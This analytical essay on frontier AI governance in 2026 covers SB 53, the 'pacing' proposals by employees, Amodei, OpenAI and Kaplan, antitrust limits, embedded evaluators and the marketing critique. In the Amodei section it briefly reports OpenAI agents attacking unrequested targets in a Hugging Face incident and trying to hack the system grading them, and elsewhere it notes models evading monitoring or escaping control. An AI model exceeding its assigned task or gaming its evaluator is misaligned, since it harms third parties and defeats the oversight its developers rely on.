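California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these statements legal weight. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

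The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's 2023 policy, but it still excludes most of the harm developers describe from lost jobs and disinformation. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic takes in every eight minutes at its third-quarter revenue rate.

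SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework, but the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic keeps its document for complying with such laws separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies outside the compliance document. A developer can therefore lawfully announce that it will pause only if its rivals do, but it could violate the ban by claiming to have safeguards that it had already dropped.

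The ban could in principle also apply to a developer that exaggerated the danger of its own model to attract attention. The attorney general would find such a case difficult to win, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and experts disagree widely about how large these risks are.

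## Calls to slow down, and the argument from China

In February 2026, Anthropic declined to promise a pause that its rivals might not match. By that autumn, its chief executive and several of those rivals were calling for slower progress, though most of their proposals still depended on other developers or government acting too. They also had to answer an objection that developers themselves had often raised, that China would carry on regardless.

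### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A copy of the list saved that evening, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 267 of them, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously, even though some of their bosses had signed by name. Those bosses included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026).

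The signatories were worried about AI that automates AI research. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes their warning that capabilities might grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They blamed competition, since "each company—and country" was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

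The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet or promise to do anything themselves. They still went further than the extinction statement of 2023, because they gave a cause and a remedy. According to Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement from their official accounts, and Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The newsletter also pointed out that the case for pacing assumes that companies are close to fully automating AI research, which not everyone accepts.

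Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab values racing while its rival slows down at 4, a joint slowdown at 3, a joint race at 2 and slowing down while its rival races at 1. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. Each would also gain by breaking a promise to slow down, so they need a penalty for breaking it.

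But a lab that fears disaster might value racing on alone at only 2.5, and would prefer to slow down if it were confident that its rival would too. Two such labs need a way to check that the other is slowing down more than they need a penalty. The amount of government help developers need therefore depends on how much they fear disaster.

### Amodei's essay of September

Pressure grew in early September. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate the pace of development, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Two days later, Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

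In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for calling for a slowdown now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei thought a more capable group with similar aims could have caused catastrophic damage. He wrote that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if the attack had been its own.

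He proposed three steps.

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

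Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and on its own. Amodei wrote that the limits on progress would require coordination across the industry, some of which would need government support. He also said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training.

The essay explains why Amodei did not support the pause letter three and a half years earlier. His question about a pause had always been "what would you do with the extra time?" Models in 2023 could not act coherently in the world or do much deceiving or hacking, so he compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He now believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

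This is a reasonable point about laboratory research but a weaker argument about institutions. The 2023 letter also asked developers to help policymakers build systems for governing AI, and legislators did not need misbehaving models to start work on auditing rules or a treaty. Amodei himself lists public deliberation among the uses of extra time in 2026, and extra time in 2023 could have been used for it too.

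Amodei had also dropped his January objection to slowing down. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that Amodei had expected autocracies to continue without restraint. Puel calls the September measures modest, but also the first that any laboratory had committed to without coordination. They do seem modest, but OpenAI had already stopped some of its training for two weeks in August without waiting for anyone.

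### Agreement from rivals, and Sacks's reply

Altman and Musk both endorsed the essay within hours. According to Berkowitz, Musk replied on X, "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. Endorsing a rival's call for restraint commits a company to little, and Musk also had a business relationship to consider, since Anthropic rents a great deal of data-centre capacity from his company. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked the government for a national testing law with the power to block unsafe models.

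The sharpest answer came from David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as telling the two companies' chief executives that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. In his view, liability and market pressure already disciplined them.

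Sacks was right that no law compels a company to train its next model. Each company could have slowed down that weekend. How much that would have achieved depends on which of the two versions of the game above is correct. If the companies mainly want to win, one that stopped would lose its place and the others would go on. If they are as frightened as they say, a credible way of checking on each other might be enough for them all to slow down. The more alarming their warnings, the harder it is for them to explain why they need anything else first.

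His faith in liability is harder to share, because courts award damages only after the harm, when the company may be unable to pay. Amodei replied in November that regulation should add to existing liability without weakening it, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval. But Amodei did not offer to accept the strictest version. He wanted companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, whereas the European rules that Constantin describes apply strict liability to software from 9 December, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

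### The obstacle in competition law

Sacks's advice to "agree" raises a legal problem. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, lets a company slow down by itself but forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts have traditionally been most suspicious of agreements to produce less or to release better products later.

A safety motive may not protect a pact between AI developers to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the claim that competition itself was harmful could not justify such a ban. A pact to slow down AI development would rest on a similar argument. Agreements to use common testing methods or share accident reports are much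 easier to defend, since companies can do both and still compete.

Nine days after Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Even a friendly administration can't prevent suits like this, because American law lets private plaintiffs bring them.

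Developers therefore approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", the administration meant building defences around companies that are already ahead. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Critics further from the administration agreed with him. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and suggested ways to structure safety talks without an exemption.

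The two requests are less contradictory than Ferguson implied. A company that wants everyone to slow down can seek a law that binds all developers or permission to make a deal with them, and it may ask for both because it doubts that it will get either. The law is safer for the public, because companies that obey a statutory limit do not need an exemption and do not get to write the limit in private. How far existing law allows such deals is still disputed. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of contributors, and one of the positions presented was that courts can already recognise genuine, narrowly drawn safety cooperation without any exemption.

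### Evaluators inside the companies

The evaluators were the part of the plan that needed nobody's permission. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access like that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It said it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations can also publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

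In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. That is a reasonable concern, and even a safety concern if leading developers cut their precautions when they see close rivals. But it means that competition has limited the outside review that was supposed to let competitors trust each other. Readers have to rely on METR's account of what it saw, though that is still better than relying on Anthropic's.

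In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already raised a different objection, that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't fine it or stop a training run. Amodei partly conceded this by also asking governments to make the evaluators compulsory, and the White House accord of September recommended similar steps. Until a law requires evaluators, a company that dislikes them can presumably ask them to leave.

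Anthropic also published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company expected these numbers to change if developers coordinated on pacing. It did not need coordination to publish them, but it evidently did not plan to change them very much on its own.

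### Perplexity as a speed limit

Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it. In November, Pachocki published a record of how well OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 had predicted text, as measured by perplexity. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wanted the industry to adopt perplexity as a shared measure.

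When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity expresses the same result as a number of choices. For example, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Lower figures are better for both. Developers calculate them after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text.

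Under Pachocki's scheme, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built this into a wider OpenAI proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted AI labs to agree on these limits. The proposal therefore depends on rivals' agreement.

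The same document contains the usual case for racing. Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", credited commercial competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, and wrote that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little unfair, because a limit that rises whenever a company proves that its safeguards are adequate can still hold up a company that fails to prove it, though Downes has a point if the company judges its own proof.

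Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which developers rarely do. He also gave three objections to basing a limit on loss. First, loss does not register reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Second, a developer can shift the figure by changing its training mix or the format of the test. Third, a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability.

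His examples, summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), support the first objection well. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability. The figures for OpenAI's models are more striking.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
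| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. OpenAI's conduct also suggests that limiting perplexity is not enough, because the company halted reinforcement learning in August when it became worried about Astra. Pachocki did allow for other measurements alongside loss, so the objection is to relying on perplexity rather than to his whole scheme. Kaplan preferred to combine several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI accelerates AI research, and offered to share data with OpenAI and others.

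A common limit would also be hard to apply in practice, because each company calculates loss with its own code. Outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not the loss values. The limit would require a shared test, run by somebody all sides trust.

### What they did alone

| | Did or promised alone | Left to rivals or government |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, July | Nothing beyond signing | Tools for pacing, built with US support |
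| Anthropic | Evaluators, published measurements, a six-week delay in training | Limits on the rate of progress, a testing law, talks with China |
| OpenAI | Two-week training pause in August, evaluators | Shared capability limits |
| Musk | An endorsement | The slowdown itself |

The measures in the middle column are real, but most only let outsiders observe developers or delay work by weeks. Everything that would slow frontier development for a year or more is in the right column. In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation that would put some of that column into law. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. None of these would bind developers in China.

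### What developers have asked for in China's name

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology industry has argued for export controls, military partnerships and less regulation on the grounds that China will not slow down. The article is one-sided, since it draws on a paper by critics of the race story, but companies' own documents support much of it.

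Anthropic has used the argument mainly to ask for controls on chips. In a 2026 policy paper, the company said that democracies must lead in AI and that their greatest advantage was computing power, which it credited partly to American export controls. It urged the United States not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, had made the same case at a Senate hearing in December 2025, calling access to advanced chips and the tools for making them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic has given up customers for this position, since it refuses to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

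OpenAI used the argument from China to ask for lighter rules. In March 2025, responding to the White House's request for ideas for a national AI plan, it proposed that federal policy spare developers the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, in return for voluntary cooperation with the government. It also asked that developers remain free to train on copyrighted works, warning that the race would be effectively over if Chinese developers had that data and Americans did not. It cited DeepSeek's latest model as evidence that the American lead was small and shrinking.

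The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes that since the mid-2010s people with industry motives have invoked an arms race with China when regulation seemed likely, including to oppose a federal data protection law. Officials have made the argument too. In January 2026, Sacks worried that with 1,200 different state AI laws "we could lose the AI race" (Fortune, 2026).

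In a statement on American AI leadership, Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejected the claim that state rules could hand China the lead and defended California's SB 53. Two American developers considered the same rival and reached opposite conclusions about regulation, so fear of China can't fully explain either argument.

The argument from China has also been used against a pause. In July 2026, eleven days before the employees' statement, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that chief executives were arguing they could not slow down for fear that China would catch up. Amodei no longer uses this argument against slowing down, but he still uses it against stopping altogether. In November he called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because, he said, authoritarian states must not build AI first.

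### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, distinguished the dangers of talking about AI as a race from those of an actual race and those of somebody winning it, which could concentrate power in very few hands. They argued that the talk can do harm even if nobody is racing, because governments that hear they are in a contest become suspicious, stop discussing common problems, and may start an actual race.

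In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was racing the United States to AGI, and warned that American policy that assumes such a race could start one. For example, if the US government announces that whoever gets AGI first will dominate and cuts off China's supply of chips, China's government has good reason to fund domestic chips and to consider what AGI could be used for. American observers can then cite that funding as proof that China was racing all along. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes part of the support for export controls to the belief that the first country to reach something like AGI wins.

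The mechanism is plausible, but showing that it has operated is much harder. In 2017, before most of the American race talk that these critics describe, China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its government would want strong AI companies whatever American executives said. Race talk may not have caused the competition, but it may have made it more hostile and more focused on AGI.

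### How close China is, and what it wants

The rivalry between companies is real. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios reported that it outranked Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer, at roughly 40 percent lower cost. Moonshot also planned to let anyone download the model. But people's preferences are a poor guide to a model's hacking or research ability. The think tank Brookings puts China's best models several months or more behind America's on a wide range of tests, and explains that export controls and limited capital leave Chinese developers short of computing power. Alibaba, one of the largest of these developers, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years. Anthropic has commitments about seventeen times as large, though over a longer period.

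China's aims are less clear. Brookings describes national programmes to put AI to use in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, rather than to reach superintelligence first. It also says that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. Chinese companies can also have ambitions that are not in their government's plans. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's Apsara conference in September 2025 that it was working towards artificial superintelligence. ÓhÉigeartaigh's critics can fairly cite this as evidence that some Chinese developers are in the race, though he can reply that it does not show a state effort to win it.

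The size of the American lead matters more to a slowdown than the motive. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. If American developers lost a year while Chinese ones kept their present speed, a lead of several months would disappear. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills to tighten chip controls. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat anyway, to the extent that they learn from American models.

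That answer works for a delay of a few months. For a longer one, either chip controls have to widen the gap a good deal or China has to slow down too, and the controls may make China less likely to slow down. Amodei wants both. One small sign that the two can coexist is that the White House set up a hotline with China in September 2026 for reporting AI incidents, while Chinese developers were still short of American chips.

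## Whether the warnings are marketing

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was calling for the AI industry to slow down while preparing to go public. OpenAI was also calling for restraint and had filed to go public. Critics concluded that the warnings were marketing, a charge that combines four different claims.

- The linguist Emily Bender and the media scholar Michael Serazio think the warnings advertise power, because a product that could end civilisation must be impressive.
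- Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, and Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes.
- David Sacks and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think developers want rules that would hold back their competitors.
- Gary Marcus thinks talk of a slowdown prepares the way for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. An Associated Press analysis in September 2026 made a similar suggestion.

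Claims that the warnings are marketing can be about why developers issue them, what effect they have, or whether they are true. Evidence on one question doesn't settle the others. A roofer who reports a leak will profit from the repair, but the leak may still be real. A sincere warning can also help sell a product without anyone intending it to.

### What the leaders said before they ran companies

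The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first point, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Seventy-two percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although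 refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

The survey shows that companies did not invent the fear of extinction. It doesn't show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because Alexander doesn't compare it with a survey of company staff. Several of his other examples, including Kokotajlo and Geoffrey Hinton, had worked for AI developers. Researchers also disagree about which danger matters. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent thought the biggest risk was that people would rule out catastrophe as impossible. Another was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

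Alexander's evidence about the leaders is stronger. On 27 October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate about AI safety strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In July 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an "arms race" in which companies would let safety slide, and hoped that they could learn to cooperate. His September 2026 essay repeated a worry and a remedy he had described nine years earlier. Altman also wrote his blog post about superhuman machines before OpenAI existed.

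Private statements are better evidence of sincerity than remarks on a podcast, since there is no public to impress. Alexander quotes an April 2026 *New Yorker* article, which reports that in 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. One idea was a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO.

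Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, didn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is one participant's memory of an old argument. If it is accurate, OpenAI's executives discussed the danger of a race in private long before they had a product to advertise, and they disagreed about what to do. Evidence that Amodei was sincere therefore can't establish what Brockman thought. In November 2026 Brockman put his name to OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence.

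These records make it very hard to believe that Amodei made up his fears to sell Claude. But a chief executive with several sincere fears still has to choose which to publicise, when to do so and what remedy to propose, and commercial interests can affect each choice. Competition can also select among sincere founders. Investors and recruits may prefer those whose fears happen to suit the business, and the others may never run a large company. Alexander's reply refutes the claim that there was a plot, but some critics never made that claim.

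### Danger as a sign of power

Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that even if the risks are real, the warnings can work as advertising, "intentional or not". He jokes that if AI could wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some of your email. The most valuable companies in history also need to persuade investors that they are selling the most powerful technology ever. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* made a similar argument soon after the pause letter of 2023. It suggested that a cynic might see apocalyptic warnings as a way for people like Elon Musk to stay in the news, but conceded that "they might actually believe it, too".

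Bender's version is easier to check. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as telling the BBC that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". If that is right, outside tests should find that the models can do less than their makers claim. Outside tests of hacking ability mostly haven't found this. They confirmed much of what Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview and supported OpenAI's "critical" rating for Astra. Her description fits forecasts better, such as Amodei's September warning about AI agents taking over the internet, because nobody can test them yet.

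Serazio's version is about buyers and investors, so it could be right even if the claims are accurate. Paid advertising is one way to test it. Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In his examples, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and handles a eulogy. A company that expected fear to sell its product to households would presumably have used fear in its commercials. Serazio calls AI "deeply unpopular" and thinks advertisers have to make it seem authentic before people will accept it.

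Businesses may respond differently, at least to warnings about hacking, but it is less clear why a warning about extinction would lead a bank to buy an AI product. An experiment could test this by telling some purchasing managers that a model's developer fears for humanity and telling others only what the model can do. No known study has done this, so Serazio's claim about the effect of the warnings is plausible but unproven.

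Anthropic does use danger commercially in another way. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk and potential together are in some ways the company's "main selling point", and reports that it courts business customers by emphasising how seriously it takes safety. The message is that AI is dangerous and that Claude comes from the careful company. This works best if customers believe both parts, so Anthropic gains from general alarm about AI, whether or not that alarm is justified, but loses from alarm about Claude.

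### Distraction from present harms

*OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, a June 2026 AFP report in The Star, quotes Whittaker as saying that "the real danger is not in the future". She pointed to job losses, expanded surveillance and growing concentrations of power. Shoker told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was once again pushing aside present dangers, such as military systems already used to kill people (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Bender imagines the companies saying "look over here" to distract from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

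The complaint is older than these warnings. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive and told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of the argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract people from real harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's release could have increased both the investment and the fear. Even if talk of extinction did attract investment, more investment would not necessarily reduce attention to present harms. The paper also finds that companies show strong concern about immediate harms when these affect their brands. It finds more merit in another version, in which executives resist regulation and argue for regulating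 themselves. That could well distract from present harms, though it isn't clear that talk of extinction causes it.

#### The distraction experiments

Reading about extinction could distract people by making them worry less about bias or false news. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

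The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening text on one subject: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style consistent across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated statements about what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

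The table shows how ratings differed between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read none. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many comparisons. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
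| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
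| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction stories distracted readers, the last seven rows should be negative. Six are positive, though only one of those is statistically significant. The seventh, the second study's result for impact, is negative and just misses the usual threshold for significance. Hoes and Gilardi call the results for impact mixed because the effect disappeared in the larger third study. Participants in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

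The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction claim. But participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, so the results can't show what years of such coverage might do. Participants could also rate themselves as more worried about every risk, whereas legislatures have limited time for hearings and newspapers have a limited number of reporters, so their attention to one risk may leave less for others.

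*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted, but notes that they leave open the effects on institutional agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Whittaker and Shoker are mainly concerned with these institutions, which the experiments did not cover.

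#### Which dangers reach the proposals

Comparing experts' worries with developers' proposals gives some idea of what the proposals leave out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three types of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. They did not agree on a leading danger. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on 26.8 percent of lists, followed by concentration of power (23.5 percent), disinformation and influence (22.1 percent), and dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 percent each).

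Anthropic's draft for a federal AI law, which leaked in October 2026, would let the government block a model only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Three of the experts' top five concerns are therefore not grounds for blocking a model, which supports the critics' complaint about emphasis. But a law about catastrophes can coexist with laws about other harms, and the draft left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. Anthropic had also accepted a damaging public fight with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, two of the present dangers that Whittaker and Shoker raise, and a company that wanted only to draw attention away from those dangers would have avoided that fight.

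### Rules that shut out rivals

Sacks accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would sideline its competitors, and AFP reports that LeCun has made similar arguments. Both men have interests of their own. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and LeCun runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. Their accusation can still be tested, because a company that wants to exclude rivals should favour rules that are expensive for newcomers and easy for the leaders to satisfy, such as a licence that takes a large legal department to obtain.

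California's SB 53, which Amodei defended, doesn't fit well with the idea that the warnings are marketing, because it requires only the largest developers to publish a safety framework. The leaked draft is a better test because Anthropic wrote it.

#### The leaked bill

Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if the risk were foreseeable and imminent, and reached about the same level of deaths, injuries or damage as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

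Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Federal law would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting at frontier developers.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that both bills require outside evaluators and override much the same state laws. But under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would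 compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price.

The draft's test for court orders blocking a model drew the angriest reaction. Judges would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell them to consider the harm of leaving the model available, and said this made him "viscerally angry". He thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, because it also prevented state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

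Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, including with good rules on company security and ways to handle models that escape containment or automate AI research. These cover some of the dangers Amodei talks about most. But the draft's enforcement was much weaker than a reader of his speeches would expect.

The draft is poor evidence for Sacks's claim. It required no licence that a small company would struggle to get, and cheap audits would suit newcomers as well as leaders. The draft better fits another kind of regulatory capture, in which weak rules protect a whole industry from stronger ones. A federal law could have that effect if it overrides state laws without letting officials raise standards later. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government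 could enforce rules on everyone.

Anthropic had reason to fear government retaliation. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company in its dispute with the Pentagon and ruled that the government had retaliated against it, as Nolan reports. The next month a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. A company in that position might well want a judge to review officials' decisions about its products, and so might anyone worried about a president punishing a critic. But a court hearing takes time, and Anthropic argues that AI is advancing too fast for existing institutions. The concern about retaliation can justify judicial review, but it doesn't explain why the court should weigh only one side's harms.

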